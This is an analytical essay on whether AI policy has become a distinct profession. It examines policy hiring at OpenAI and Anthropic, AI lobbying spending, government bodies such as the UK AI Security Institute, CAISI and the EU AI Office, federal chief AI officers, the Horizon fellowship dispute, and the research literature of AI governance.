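The people who built OpenAI's government affairs operation came from different careers. Anna Makanju, who oversaw its first approaches to governments, had been a national security official under President Obama and then held policy jobs at Starlink and Facebook. Chris Lehane, a veteran political operative, worked on policy and communications at Airbnb before becoming OpenAI's vice president of global affairs. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) describes his approach to American regulation,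 which he calls "reverse federalism". Because Congress has struggled to pass technology laws, OpenAI encourages large states to adopt similar rules that add up to a national standard. Curi credits the company with influencing the AI transparency laws of California and New York.

In September 2026 Lehane's team gained three people to work on state policy:

- Jessica Schumer, who covers the Northeast, had led Amazon's public policy work in New York. She was earlier chief of staff of the Council of Economic Advisers in the Obama administration, and her father leads the Democrats in the Senate.
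- Caulder Harvill-Childs, who covers the Southeast, had managed public policy for Meta and had worked for the Republican speaker of the Georgia House.
- Thomas MacLellan, who leads on state cyber defence, had more than twenty years' experience in cybersecurity and public policy, including at Palo Alto Networks, Symantec and the National Governors Association.

In Curi's account, these hires brought contacts in both parties, experience of state politics and, in MacLellan's case, expertise in a neighbouring subject, but none had worked at an AI policy institute. OpenAI was hiring people who already knew how to do policy work for a technology company and could learn about AI after they joined.

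Government affairs at OpenAI also overlaps with public relations. Lehane ran communications as well for most of 2026, after the previous head left in January. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications*, says that Hazelbaker, the permanent replacement, would start in early December and report to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hazelbaker had spent 11 years at Uber and earlier worked for Snap and Google. In November, OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, to advise on national security.

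Some of these jobs may not last long enough to become careers. The Straits Times, citing an unnamed source, reported that Sanghyun Lee, who led OpenAI's public policy work across Australia, Japan, Korea, India and Southeast Asia, was leaving after six months (*OpenAI’s Singapore-based APAC policy head leaving job after 6 months, source says*, 2026). One departure is weak evidence, though, and Lee may have gone on to similar work elsewhere.

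Dean Ball set up Strategic Futures, a new policy research team at OpenAI, in July 2026, less than two years after AGI Readiness closed. He had been a senior policy adviser on AI at the White House (Axios, *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026) and then a think-tank scholar. His team studies subjects including catastrophic risk, the labour market, and AI systems that improve themselves. It also works on proposals for legislation and on OpenAI's internal governance, so research and advocacy are less clearly separated than they appear on the organisation chart.

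Ball also negotiated some of the freedom that Brundage had missed. He does not need OpenAI's approval for what he writes in his own newsletter, although he accepts limits on subjects such as lawsuits and unreleased products. Ball writes in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) that posts on the team's official blog generally express their authors' views, not company positions. The first post is about how a free society could prevent AI from concentrating political power, a question that a political theorist at a university might also study.

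### Anthropic

Anthropic's public policy team tripled in 2025, according to a company statement reported in Field's *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight*. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence*, which covers the same reorganisation in March 2026, describes the team as "tripling" at that time. The two probably describe the same expansion, but there may have been a second one. Either way, the growth rate means little without a starting number, since a team that grows from four people to twelve has also tripled.

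In March 2026 Anthropic divided its policy work between two organisations. Clark, who had led public policy for more than five years, became head of public benefit and took charge of the new Anthropic Institute. Sarah Heck, previously head of external affairs, took over Public Policy and reported to Daniela Amodei. Heck had worked on entrepreneurship at Stripe, a payments company, and at the White House National Security Council, where she also worked on public diplomacy.

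Anthropic says Public Policy handles areas in which the company "has defined priorities and perspectives", such as export controls, model transparency and protecting households from higher energy bills, while the Institute is meant to do research and publish the results. The Institute brought together about 30 people from three existing research teams. The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of the models' abilities, Societal Impacts studies how people use them, and Economic Research tracks their effects on jobs and the wider economy.

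The Institute's founding hires had established careers in other disciplines. Anton Korinek is an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, and Matt Botvinick, who leads the work on AI and the rule of law, had been a professor of neural computation and a research director at Google DeepMind. Zoë Hitzig had studied the social and economic effects of AI at OpenAI. Clark told Field that he expected the staff to double every year for the foreseeable future.

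Clark's reasons for changing jobs suggest that research and advocacy compete for time even when one person can do both. Looking back on 2025, he found he had focused more on policy matters such as SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, than on AI research and development and other subjects he wanted to pursue. The Institute still serves Anthropic's commercial interests. Clark said that "people tend to buy trust" and that the company had always considered its safety research a source of profit.

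Anthropic has recruited its government affairs staff partly by political party, much as a bank or an airline would choose its lobbyists. Varnham O'Regan reports that it almost gave its top government relations job to a Republican, after its earlier hires from the Biden administration had annoyed Trump officials, but then promoted Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration. Its federal team includes registered lobbyists from both parties, and it also pays outside firms with ties to each, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term*.

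Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is harder to compare with these two companies because Google had a large lobbying operation long before the current interest in AI, and its staff who work on AI rules need not belong to the laboratory. McAleese's 2025 count is also of limited use because it left out Anthropic. The size of the Anthropic Institute only six months later suggests that the count understated the companies' policy staff, even allowing for the engineers on the Institute's red team.

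### What the lobbying figures measure

Spending on lobbying is easier to measure than staff, because American law requires companies to disclose it. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, adds up the federal disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia. Together they spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

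These sums are still modest for the technology industry. Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). That is more than 75% of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent together.

The three companies' spending total is a poor guide to how many people work on AI policy. It covers only federal lobbying, so it leaves out policy research and the state campaigns for which OpenAI hired Schumer and Harvill-Childs. Because Nvidia sells chips, much of its lobbying may concern trade. A company can also spend more without creating a policy job by hiring an outside firm whose lobbyists have clients in several industries.

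The timing suggests that spending has risen in response to possible regulation. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, and federal agencies may also act. Some companies favour more regulation, so not all of this money is spent opposing it. But if the main cause is the number of bills, demand for lobbyists could fall once Congress has passed a major law or lost interest. An occupation can survive such a fall if its members have other work in the same subject, but government affairs staff who came from Amazon and Meta could return to lobbying on something else.

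### Whether bigger teams make a profession

The growth of these teams supports the claim that AI policy is an occupation. Companies now pay people to work on it full-time, in several countries and at several levels of seniority. Clark and Brundage have each worked on it for many years, Clark at two companies. Job titles are less settled. Senior posts at OpenAI or Anthropic use terms such as public policy, global affairs, strategic futures and public benefit, and a newcomer could not easily tell from them who lobbies and who does research.

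The growth of these teams is weak evidence that AI policy is a profession. It shows that companies want the work done, but they could want it just as much if any experienced lobbyist or economist could do it. OpenAI's September hires suggest that, for state lobbying at least, experience in government affairs at another technology company is enough. More jobs of this kind also would not bring AI policy closer to the established professions on Wilensky's scale, because company lobbying, like public relations, is persuasion on behalf of a business.

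The separation of research from advocacy suggests the companies are applying two older occupations to a new subject. OpenAI's 2024 reorganisation is a good example of what Abbott meant by competition between occupations. A team that claimed AGI readiness as its subject lost its economic work to a chief economist, and some of its policy work had already gone to people from politics and government relations. If OpenAI's leaders had thought these tasks required a distinct kind of expert, they would have had a reason to keep them together.

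However, the separation may simply result from growth, since organisations and professions both tend to specialise as they grow. A law firm's litigation and tax lawyers work in different departments but belong to the same profession. Unlike lawyers, though, the companies' policy staff do not seem to share a training or a qualification. Clark has worked on both sides of Anthropic's division, but Korinek could go back to teaching economics and Schumer to representing a retailer. Most of this evidence comes from announcements about senior people, whom companies may choose for their reputation and contacts, so junior staff could be more alike.

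A better defence of the claim is that knowledge of AI now shapes both research and lobbying. Anthropic's draft bill draws on this knowledge throughout. The bill would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing an assessment. A lobbyist negotiating these clauses needs some idea of what an evaluator can find out about a model and how quickly.

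Cuéllar's appointment in August 2026 also suggests that policy jobs at AI companies call for knowledge of AI. Anthropic chose Cuéllar to lead its policy and government relations worldwide, and Cuéllar had begun organising university classes on AI nearly a decade earlier. Cuéllar also co-led the California working group on advanced AI, and a 2025 study from that work informed SB 53. In research, Hitzig connects Anthropic's economic work with the training of its models, which an economist who knew nothing about training would struggle to do.

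This defence shows that policy staff need to know about AI, but lobbyists and researchers in every industry have to learn about the industry they work in. A pharmaceutical company's lobbyist must understand clinical trials but is still called a lobbyist. The bill's thresholds resemble those in California's existing AI laws, and adapting one statute into another is ordinary work for a legislative lawyer. Cuéllar was also a justice of California's Supreme Court and president of a large foreign policy institute, so his knowledge of AI was probably only part of his appeal. Ball did not require expertise in machine learning or AI policy, even for a team meant to shape policy on the most advanced AI. He wanted people from many disciplines who could work with OpenAI's technical staff.

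## AI policy staff in government

Governments now run offices that work only on AI, and the United States requires its agencies to name chief AI officers. Governments hire for these posts mostly through existing job classes for computer specialists, scientists, lawyers and administrators, and so far have not created a separate class for AI policy. When they relax the usual rules on pay or recruitment, they do so to attract people with technical skills, who may know nothing about AI policy.

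| Body | Main work | Whom it employs | Terms of employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing advanced models and studying their risks | Mainly AI researchers, engineers and security specialists, with some policy staff | Civil service posts, with an allowance for technical staff |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Testing models, writing guidelines and voluntary standards | Engineers, AI scientists, biologists, measurement scientists | Existing federal job series |
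| European AI Office | Enforcing EU rules on general-purpose models, coordinating policy | Lawyers, technologists, economists, policy officers | Permanent officials and contract staff under existing EU categories |
| US chief AI officers | Overseeing their own agency's use of AI | Mostly senior technology and data officials | Usually an extra title for somebody already in post |

### The British and American testing bodies

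The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A Conservative government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Labour government that followed kept it and renamed it. The institute's August 2026 recruitment notice, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, advertises "direct lines to No. 10", the Prime Minister's office.

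The AI Security Institute has different hiring rules for technical and non-technical staff. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Non-technical staff must meet the ordinary civil service nationality requirements, for example through Commonwealth citizenship or settled status. Security vetting further limits who can fill some posts, since the highest clearance usually requires ten years of UK residence.

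Technical staff also receive an allowance that roughly doubles their basic pay. In the AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager* advert, the lowest of three levels has a base salary of £42,495 and an allowance of between £42,505 and £52,505. The highest has a base salary of £68,770 and an allowance of up to £66,230. A programme manager coordinates researchers and may write little code, so the allowance also goes to some staff who do not run the tests. For a more specialised research post, the institute gave a range of £65,000 to £145,000 for most offers. It placed that job outside the civil service's pay framework for digital and data specialists, saying the work demands technical expertise in AI safety. The employer's pension contribution depends only on the base salary.

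British civil servants normally have to win their posts in open competition, but the Civil Service Commission, which enforces this rule, allowed the institute to appoint some specialists as exceptions (*Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority*, 2026). Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology adviser, said the process had let it compete for "highly technical, globally sought-after talent". Leung had earlier worked on AI governance at Oxford and at OpenAI, so a career in AI policy can lead to a senior post at the institute. But the Commission has since used the same approach with other organisations, which suggests that it sees the arrangement as a remedy for urgent shortages of any kind.

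The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and took a third name, abbreviated CAISSI, in September 2026. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists six small teams. Four test models or try to make them more secure, including one for cyberattacks and one for chemistry and biology. A fifth studies how AI performs in real workplaces. The sixth, Partnerships, manages agreements with companies and helps write guidelines and voluntary standards. Staff must be US citizens, and none of the teams was hiring at the end of September 2026.

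An earlier advert for the Frontier Assessment team shows how AI jobs fit into the federal system. NIST called the post "Member of Technical Staff", a title that AI companies use, but classified it in series 2210, the existing category for information technology management. Applicants had to show experience in machine learning or software engineering, and a degree could not substitute for it. They also had to meet the general requirements of the series, which include customer service. The appointment could last up to four years. NIST used direct-hire authority, a faster procedure for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. Under this procedure, the agency does not rank applicants or give preference to veterans.

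The person in this job would run tests, but would also track competition between countries, analyse trends in AI and brief officials. A researcher at CSET does much of the same work and calls it policy research. The overlap is even greater in the Partnerships team, where NIST wanted somebody to develop guidelines, negotiate technical points, present ideas persuasively and deal with standards organisations. Although this is largely policy work, NIST advertised for a computer scientist, and a policy specialist without a technical background would have struggled to qualify.

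NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also lists a more plainly political function for the centre, which is to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That calls for diplomacy, although none of the six teams has diplomacy as its main task.

### The European AI Office and China's institutions

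The European AI Office has a greater need for lawyers because it enforces the EU's AI Act. The European Commission set it up in 2024 inside its directorate for digital policy, partly from units that already worked on AI. The office supervises developers of general-purpose models under the Act, coordinates national regulators, and supports AI research and adoption. Its staff of more than 125 includes lawyers, economists, policy officers and technology specialists.

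The Commission recruited many of the specialists as contract agents, a category of temporary staff that EU institutions use for many kinds of work. Permanent officials in the office belong to the same career system as officials who work on farming or transport, and they can later move to another department. An official may therefore work on AI policy for five years while remaining a Commission official by occupation.

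China has spread AI policy work among bodies that existed before the current interest in it. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online content, took the lead on rules for recommendation algorithms and generative AI. The industry and science ministries also have responsibilities, and technical committees write standards. In 2025 Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign safety institutes, but it is a network of existing universities, laboratories and state research bodies. A government can evidently regulate AI in detail without an office like Britain's, which weakens the idea that regulating AI must produce a separate group of specialists.

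### Chief AI officers

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required each federal agency to appoint a chief AI officer. Most of the work is organisational AI governance, which means tracking how the agency uses AI, managing the risks and encouraging useful applications. The post is therefore weaker evidence than its title suggests that the American government regards AI policy as a job of its own. The work does overlap somewhat with public policy. According to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, the Trump administration's 2025 guidance also has these officers advise the head of the agency and support its work with standards and international bodies.

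The White House budget office wanted the chief AI officer role to be distinct from general responsibility for data or computing. It asked for real expertise in AI and set a minimum rank near the top of the civil service, but it let agencies give the title to an official who already had another job. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a search of 266 agencies' public records in October 2024 found 80 named chief AI officers. Of these, 71 held another senior post, most often chief information officer. Only the Justice Department had brought in someone from outside government, a professor of computer science and public affairs.

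Their education followed no clear pattern. Wang and colleagues found that 32 had first degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and 34 had degrees in other subjects, with no information on the remaining 14. Three had doctorates in computer science and three had law degrees. Just over half had worked in technology outside government, but few of those had worked in AI. One officer the researchers interviewed thought the council of chief AI officers knew too little about AI.

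Combining posts had practical advantages. Officials in small agencies told the researchers that there might not be enough work for a full-time officer, and an insider already knew the agency's systems. Funding was also limited. About two thirds of agencies requested no specific funding for AI in their 2025 budgets. Excluding the Defense Department, which wanted $435 million, the agencies that did request funding asked for an average of $270,000 for the officer's staff and operations, which would pay for perhaps two people.

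The Trump administration kept the post of chief AI officer but changed its emphasis. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news service, an official fact sheet called for "change agents and AI advocates" in place of officers who oversaw layers of bureaucracy. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) describes the same shift in the officers' council. Biden's staff created the council to coordinate governance, and Trump's staff have used it to speed up adoption. This is a problem for any claim to common professional standards, because a new administration can redefine what a good chief AI officer does.

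In 2025 FedScoop's *Here are the agency officials leading AI deployment under Trump* identified 17 of the council's roughly two dozen members, 13 of whom also ran their agency's information systems, data or technology. The health department had previously given the job to a Yale undergraduate on an acting basis.

By October 2026, many federal agencies had no publicly known permanent chief AI officer. GovCIO Media & Research's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* covers 25 agencies. It lists the chief AI officer as unknown at six, including the Justice Department, where the previous officer, a professor, left in early 2025. Seven more agencies had only an acting officer. Some of the unknown posts may be filled by people whose names the agencies have not published, so fewer may be vacant than the list suggests.

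A survey by the Data Foundation and Deloitte can help check these rosters, but it is very small. GovCIO Media & Research's *Why Federal Tech Leaders Are Wearing Many Hats* reports the survey's finding that 30% of responding chief data officers also served as chief AI officer in 2025. Only 12% of the 189 people approached replied, so the figure is based on about seven officials. The article's own review found that at least 11 of the 15 cabinet departments combined some of their top technology jobs. The pattern may extend beyond the United States. When Australia ordered its agencies to appoint chief AI officers, iTnews' *Federal chief AI officer roles set to go to existing APS staffers* found that agencies seemed likely to add the duties to an existing senior role.

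### How outsiders enter government

Government offices also borrow staff. The American Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets a federal agency take people on loan from universities, state governments and some non-profits, usually for up to two years at first. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists guest researcher arrangements alongside federal jobs, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* also mentions collaborations with non-profits. One CAISI team takes part in a National Academies research associateship programme, which has two application rounds a year. These routes suit scientists who want to work in government temporarily and then return to a laboratory.

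The EU relied on outsiders to draft its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which sets out how developers can comply with parts of the AI Act. The Commission appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, who led four working groups and revised the text in response to comments from nearly 1,000 participants. They published the final version in July 2025. Besides GovAI's Markus Anderljung, the group included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the law professor Alexander Peukert and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The Commission evidently wanted several kinds of expertise and did not expect to find them in one occupation. A scientific panel of independent experts gives it longer-term advice and can warn the AI Office about risks from particular models.

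Two American non-profits pay people to work in government offices that could not otherwise afford or find them. TechCongress, one of the two, has placed engineers, computer scientists and other technologists with members and committees of Congress since 2016. Its main fellowship lasts about a year. TechCongress pays the fellows a stipend, and the congressional office directs their work. Christopher Soghoian, a computer security researcher and one of the first fellows, stayed in policy afterwards, but he advised Senator Ron Wyden on privacy and cybersecurity rather than AI.

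The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, focuses on AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies. It selects fellows, trains them in how Washington works and supports them in full-time placements of up to two years at federal agencies, congressional offices or think tanks. Each host decides whether to accept a fellow. Horizon is closer than TechCongress to a regular entry route into AI policy, because it chooses people partly for their interest in the subject and gives them shared training. Fellows still need to find a permanent job afterwards, which may be outside government, at a think tank or a company.

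### The dispute over Horizon fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, with money from Open Philanthropy. Some of the fellows worked in offices that were helping to shape AI legislation. Open Philanthropy was known for its concern about catastrophic risks from future AI and had ties to leading AI companies. Critics in the article feared that fellows would draw legislators' attention towards those risks and away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They also worried that licensing advanced models, which some people in the same network favoured, would protect the largest developers from competitors.

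Horizon replied that it did not promote particular policies and that its fellows worked for the offices that hosted them. Open Philanthropy said Horizon ran the programme independently. Neither denied the funding, so the disagreement was about influence.

Nobody produced evidence that the funder had told fellows what to recommend, but a funder can influence Congress without doing so. If a foundation pays for advisers who share its concerns, Congress will have more of them than it would have hired with its own money, even if each adviser is honest and follows the host office's instructions. Horizon's defence that offices choose their fellows only partly answers this, because they choose from the people Horizon has selected. On the other hand, legislators are free to ignore a fellow, and offices with few technical staff have an obvious reason to want one. Private organisations had also paid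 for congressional fellows since at least 1973, when the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) began placing scientists in Congress.

The argument widened beyond one funder in December 2023, when Politico reported that technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, had helped pay for AI fellows whom the AAAS placed in Senate offices. Those companies had a more direct commercial interest in the legislation than a foundation did. Horizon continued to recruit new groups of fellows. Measuring how much influence such placements have would require comparing the bills, hearings and amendments of offices that took fellows with those of similar offices that did not. The results would still be hard to interpret, because legislators who already worry about advanced AI are more likely to ask for a fellow who does too.

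### Whether state demand creates a profession

A government can create steady demand for a kind of work by setting up an office, giving it duties and paying for staff. The offices in London, Washington and Brussels have created such demand for AI policy work, making it more of an occupation than it was in 2022. A government can go further by giving the work its own job class, qualifications and line of promotion.

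In the AI in Government Act of 2020, Congress instructed the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal job categories, either to create a new occupational series for AI work or to update an existing one. OPM responded in April 2024 with *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance* (Hinton, 2024), which treated AI work as running across existing series. OPM has since revised the standard for the information technology series, and its *Issuance of the Competency-Based Position Classification Standard* mentions AI alongside cybersecurity and cloud computing. In April 2026, OPM also began to merge job series, according to its *Modernization and Consolidation of Occupational Series* (2026), and these mergers make a new series for AI less likely.

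This is the clearest case of a government deciding whether AI work is an occupation, and it decided against a separate category. The decision has limited bearing on AI policy, because the act was about AI work inside agencies and a new series would mostly have covered people who build, buy or manage AI systems. Federal job classes are also a poor guide to what counts as an occupation. Many of the government's cybersecurity specialists are also in the information technology series, yet few people would deny that cybersecurity is an occupation.

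Both the British and the American exceptions to normal hiring rules favour technical staff. In August 2026 OPM told agencies to include AI in their recruitment plans for the following year, and *OPM Directs Agencies to Prioritize AI and Tech Hiring* (Bordoloi, 2026) lists AI with software engineering, data science and other technical fields. Governments seem to believe that people who understand AI systems are scarce and that people who can make policy are not. They may be wrong, since officials who can do both are probably rarer than either, but their hiring rules have no separate category for such officials.

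Changes of government have disrupted the American offices more than the British one. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie presents the 2025 renaming of the US AI Safety Institute as a continuation of its core mission with support from both parties. In *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, Stanciuc (2026) considers the change more than cosmetic, because the emphasis moved from safety towards standards and innovation. Both are partly right, since the centre still tests models for dangerous abilities in biology and computer security but now also has the task of opposing foreign regulation.

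The centre's leadership has been less stable than its work. Chris Fall, who became director in 2026, had been an Energy Department official and then a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. He resigned in July after about three months. Morris's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. A draft from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish the centre in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

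In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order defines the new term as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, so nobody's duties change. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that both terms were in use on official websites in December. By then, California's governor had ordered state agencies to keep the old term. A recognised name is part of what makes an occupation, but a chief AI officer in one federal department may now have the same job as a chief SI officer in another.

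Trump's choice of people to coordinate AI policy is stronger evidence against a distinct profession. In October he named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force: the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the Office of Personnel Management. The force reports to him and his chief of staff and has no budget or legal authority of its own (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, had been a federal prosecutor and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Presidents often give such posts to trusted generalists, in AI as well as in health and defence, but health and defence have professions below the political level. In AI policy, that level consists largely of engineers, scientists, lawyers and technology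 managers whose government jobs still carry those older titles.

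## Whether AI policy has a body of knowledge of its own

Wilensky and Abbott disagree about licences and codes, but both regard expert knowledge as essential to a profession. The argument that AI policy meets this requirement depends on three claims: a profession needs abstract knowledge that outsiders lack, AI policy has such knowledge, and the people who do AI policy share it, whether they work for an institute, a company or a government. If all three are true, AI policy passes the knowledge test, although it could still fail the others.

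Most people would agree that a profession needs abstract knowledge, but that knowledge can come from other fields. Medicine took much of its knowledge from chemistry and biology, and it is still a profession because doctors can apply that knowledge to patients in ways that chemists cannot. AI policy can therefore borrow from law and economics and still meet this requirement, unless lawyers and economists could do the work about as well after a short briefing.

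### Dafoe's research agenda

The best-known early attempt to define the subject is *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), by GovAI's founder. It describes the central problem as devising global norms, policies and institutions that would make advanced AI beneficial. Dafoe wrote for people who prioritize extreme risks, including many in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.

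Dafoe divided the subject into three areas and compared them to parts of building a city. Research on the technical landscape covers what AI systems could do, how soon, and how hard it is to make them safe, much as a city's builders need to know the price and strength of steel. Research on AI politics is about what companies, governments and the public want and how their rivalries could harm everyone. Research on ideal governance is about what institutions people would build if they could cooperate, which corresponds to the city's master plan. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, Dafoe adds a fourth heading, "Policy", for turning long-term goals into near-term measures. The work of OpenAI's lobbyists and the European AI Office's policy officers falls mostly under this fourth heading.

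The questions in the agenda belong together, but most of the methods come from other disciplines. Dafoe wanted economic modellers, forecasters and historians of technology to study the technical landscape, along with people who understand AI. He thought research on AI politics would benefit from specialists in domestic politics, international relations and national security, and that the study of values needed scholars of ethics, psychology and religion. He noted that political scientists and economists already study how to design institutions, and advised learning from them and recruiting them "rather than trying to reinvent good governance". His abstract for *Governing the AI Revolution*, a talk at Stanford University's CISAC, also called for the whole of social science.

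In 2018, Dafoe thought newcomers might need several months to get up to speed, compared with the years it takes to contribute to a mature field. On this estimate, a capable lawyer or economist would need more than a few weeks to learn the subject, but far less time than medical or legal training takes. There was much less to read then than there is now.

One question in the agenda does seem specific to AI policy. Dafoe asked how much safety a developer gets for a given amount of money, computing power, talent and testing time. If safe systems perform nearly as well as unsafe ones, ordinary regulation may be enough. If making systems safe greatly reduces their performance, and a small lead over competitors brings large profits or military power, developers will be tempted to neglect safety and governments may need drastic measures. An economist would recognise the form of this problem but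 could not solve it without knowing how people build and test models. Dafoe could not solve it either, and the views he listed ranged from safety adding 1% to the cost of development to it adding more than 100%, along with the view that we don't know. The agenda is therefore better evidence that AI policy has its own questions than that it has its own body of knowledge.

### Maas's review of the literature

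By 2023 the literature was much larger. Maas (2023) sorted it by purpose in *Advanced AI governance*, a review for LawAI with almost 800 notes. Some of the work clarifies the problem, for example by estimating when advanced AI will arrive and who will build it. Some identifies options by finding out who could influence AI, how they could do it, and how others might persuade them to. The rest makes proposals, such as licences for developers or a new treaty. Maas found that the work on the problem was better organised than the work on concrete proposals.

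Maas's scheme does not show that AI policy has its own way of reasoning, because it would suit research on pensions equally well. The scheme looks similar to Abbott's division of professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment, but students of policy analysis also learn to define a problem, compare the alternatives and recommend one.

Maas also wrote that the field lacked "internal and external clarity" about its research programmes and had "no clear, integrated map" of the subject and its gaps. He had a reason to emphasise this confusion, since his literature review was meant to reduce it, but his selection of sources supports the complaint. He did not want to police the field's boundaries, so he included anything that might help answer its questions, even studies of other technologies by people with no interest in AI. The review covers the history of nuclear weapons, electricity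 and genetically modified crops. It also lists a dozen names for advanced AI, from "strong AI" to "superintelligence", and Maas thought the terms needed a separate report, LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*.

Maas estimated that he had covered at best about 70% of the relevant research, partly because much of the important work was unpublished. Insiders therefore know things that outsiders don't, but in this case only because they can read the unpublished work. Doctors and lawyers publish most of what they know, yet laymen still cannot practise medicine or law by reading it. Wilensky's test is about this kind of skill, acquired under supervision, and access to unpublished papers is not evidence of it.

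### Specialist results and applied results

Much of the literature applies an established discipline to a new case. LawAI's *International AI Institutions* describes existing types of international organisation and considers whether each would suit AI. Dafoe's agenda discusses four types. The weakest would only set safety standards, while the strongest, based on early plans for atomic energy, would itself control the dangerous technology. Schiff's *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (2026) compares possible futures for AI rules with the rules for aviation, climate change, organic food and open-source software. A specialist in international law or regulation could probably have written most of this work after reading about AI for a while.

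However, knowing about other technologies may not be enough. In an interview, Dafoe warned that lessons from the past might not apply well to AI, which involves different countries and companies and broader stakes. Somebody has to notice where a comparison fails. For instance, nuclear inspectors can look for uranium, but a trained AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. An international lawyer who knew the nuclear treaties thoroughly could miss that difference, which is probably the best argument for specialists.

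The proposal to regulate AI through computer chips is the strongest example of a specialist result. Training the most advanced models takes large numbers of specialised chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. Researchers concluded that governments could detect or prevent forbidden training by monitoring the supply chain, inspecting data centres and building controls into the chips. An export lawyer would know the legal tools and a chip engineer what the hardware can do, but neither would be likely to produce the whole proposal alone. The proposal also raises questions that only somebody familiar with AI research would think to ask. For example, Dafoe described a "hardware overhang", in which a better algorithm suddenly makes chips people already own far more useful. If that happened, limits on the sale of new chips would come too late.

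Specialist and borrowed work are sometimes hard to separate. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) compares how fully federal documents cover each sector with how vulnerable experts think that sector is to risks from AI. It uses two Massachusetts Institute of Technology projects, one that maps AI governance documents and one that surveys experts on AI risks. Those sources exist because some people specialise in AI governance, but the methods are common in policy research. They include the Delphi survey, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds.

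AI policy therefore seems to have some knowledge of its own, mainly where a rule depends on how developers build and test AI systems. Much of that knowledge overlaps with technical AI governance, which engineers can also claim. Some of it may not last, since Maas expected his review to be out of date before long. Medical knowledge also changes, but it includes stable subjects such as anatomy.

### Journals, conferences, textbooks and degrees

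Established disciplines have journals whose editors and reviewers decide what counts as good work. Research on AI governance mostly appears in the journals of other disciplines. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025) analysed 510 publications and found them spread across law, engineering, public administration, education and health care. *Computer Law & Security Review* had published 12 relevant articles, and *IEEE Access* and *Government Information Quarterly* seven each. Lawyers may therefore judge AI policy papers at one journal and engineers at another.

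Scholars from older disciplines also survey the literature with their own questions in mind. Debelak, Pevcin and Hržica (2026), who work in a faculty of public administration, mapped research on AI regulation from 2018 to 2025 in *AI spring and its regulation discourse*. One of their aims was to identify which public administration mechanisms remained underdeveloped in that research.

HumanXAI's *The Regulatory Imagination* (2026) reports that a 2026 conference at the University of Glasgow for early-career researchers on AI regulation covered labour law, data protection, consumer rights and intellectual property. These branches of law existed long before anyone regulated AI. Some narrower subjects have developed further. Schiff, who dates AI policy as a field to about 2016, writes that problems such as algorithmic fairness now have their own specialists, journals and conferences. Fairness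 researchers can often turn their question into something measurable, which makes it easier to agree on what counts as progress, but AI policy as a whole has no common measure.

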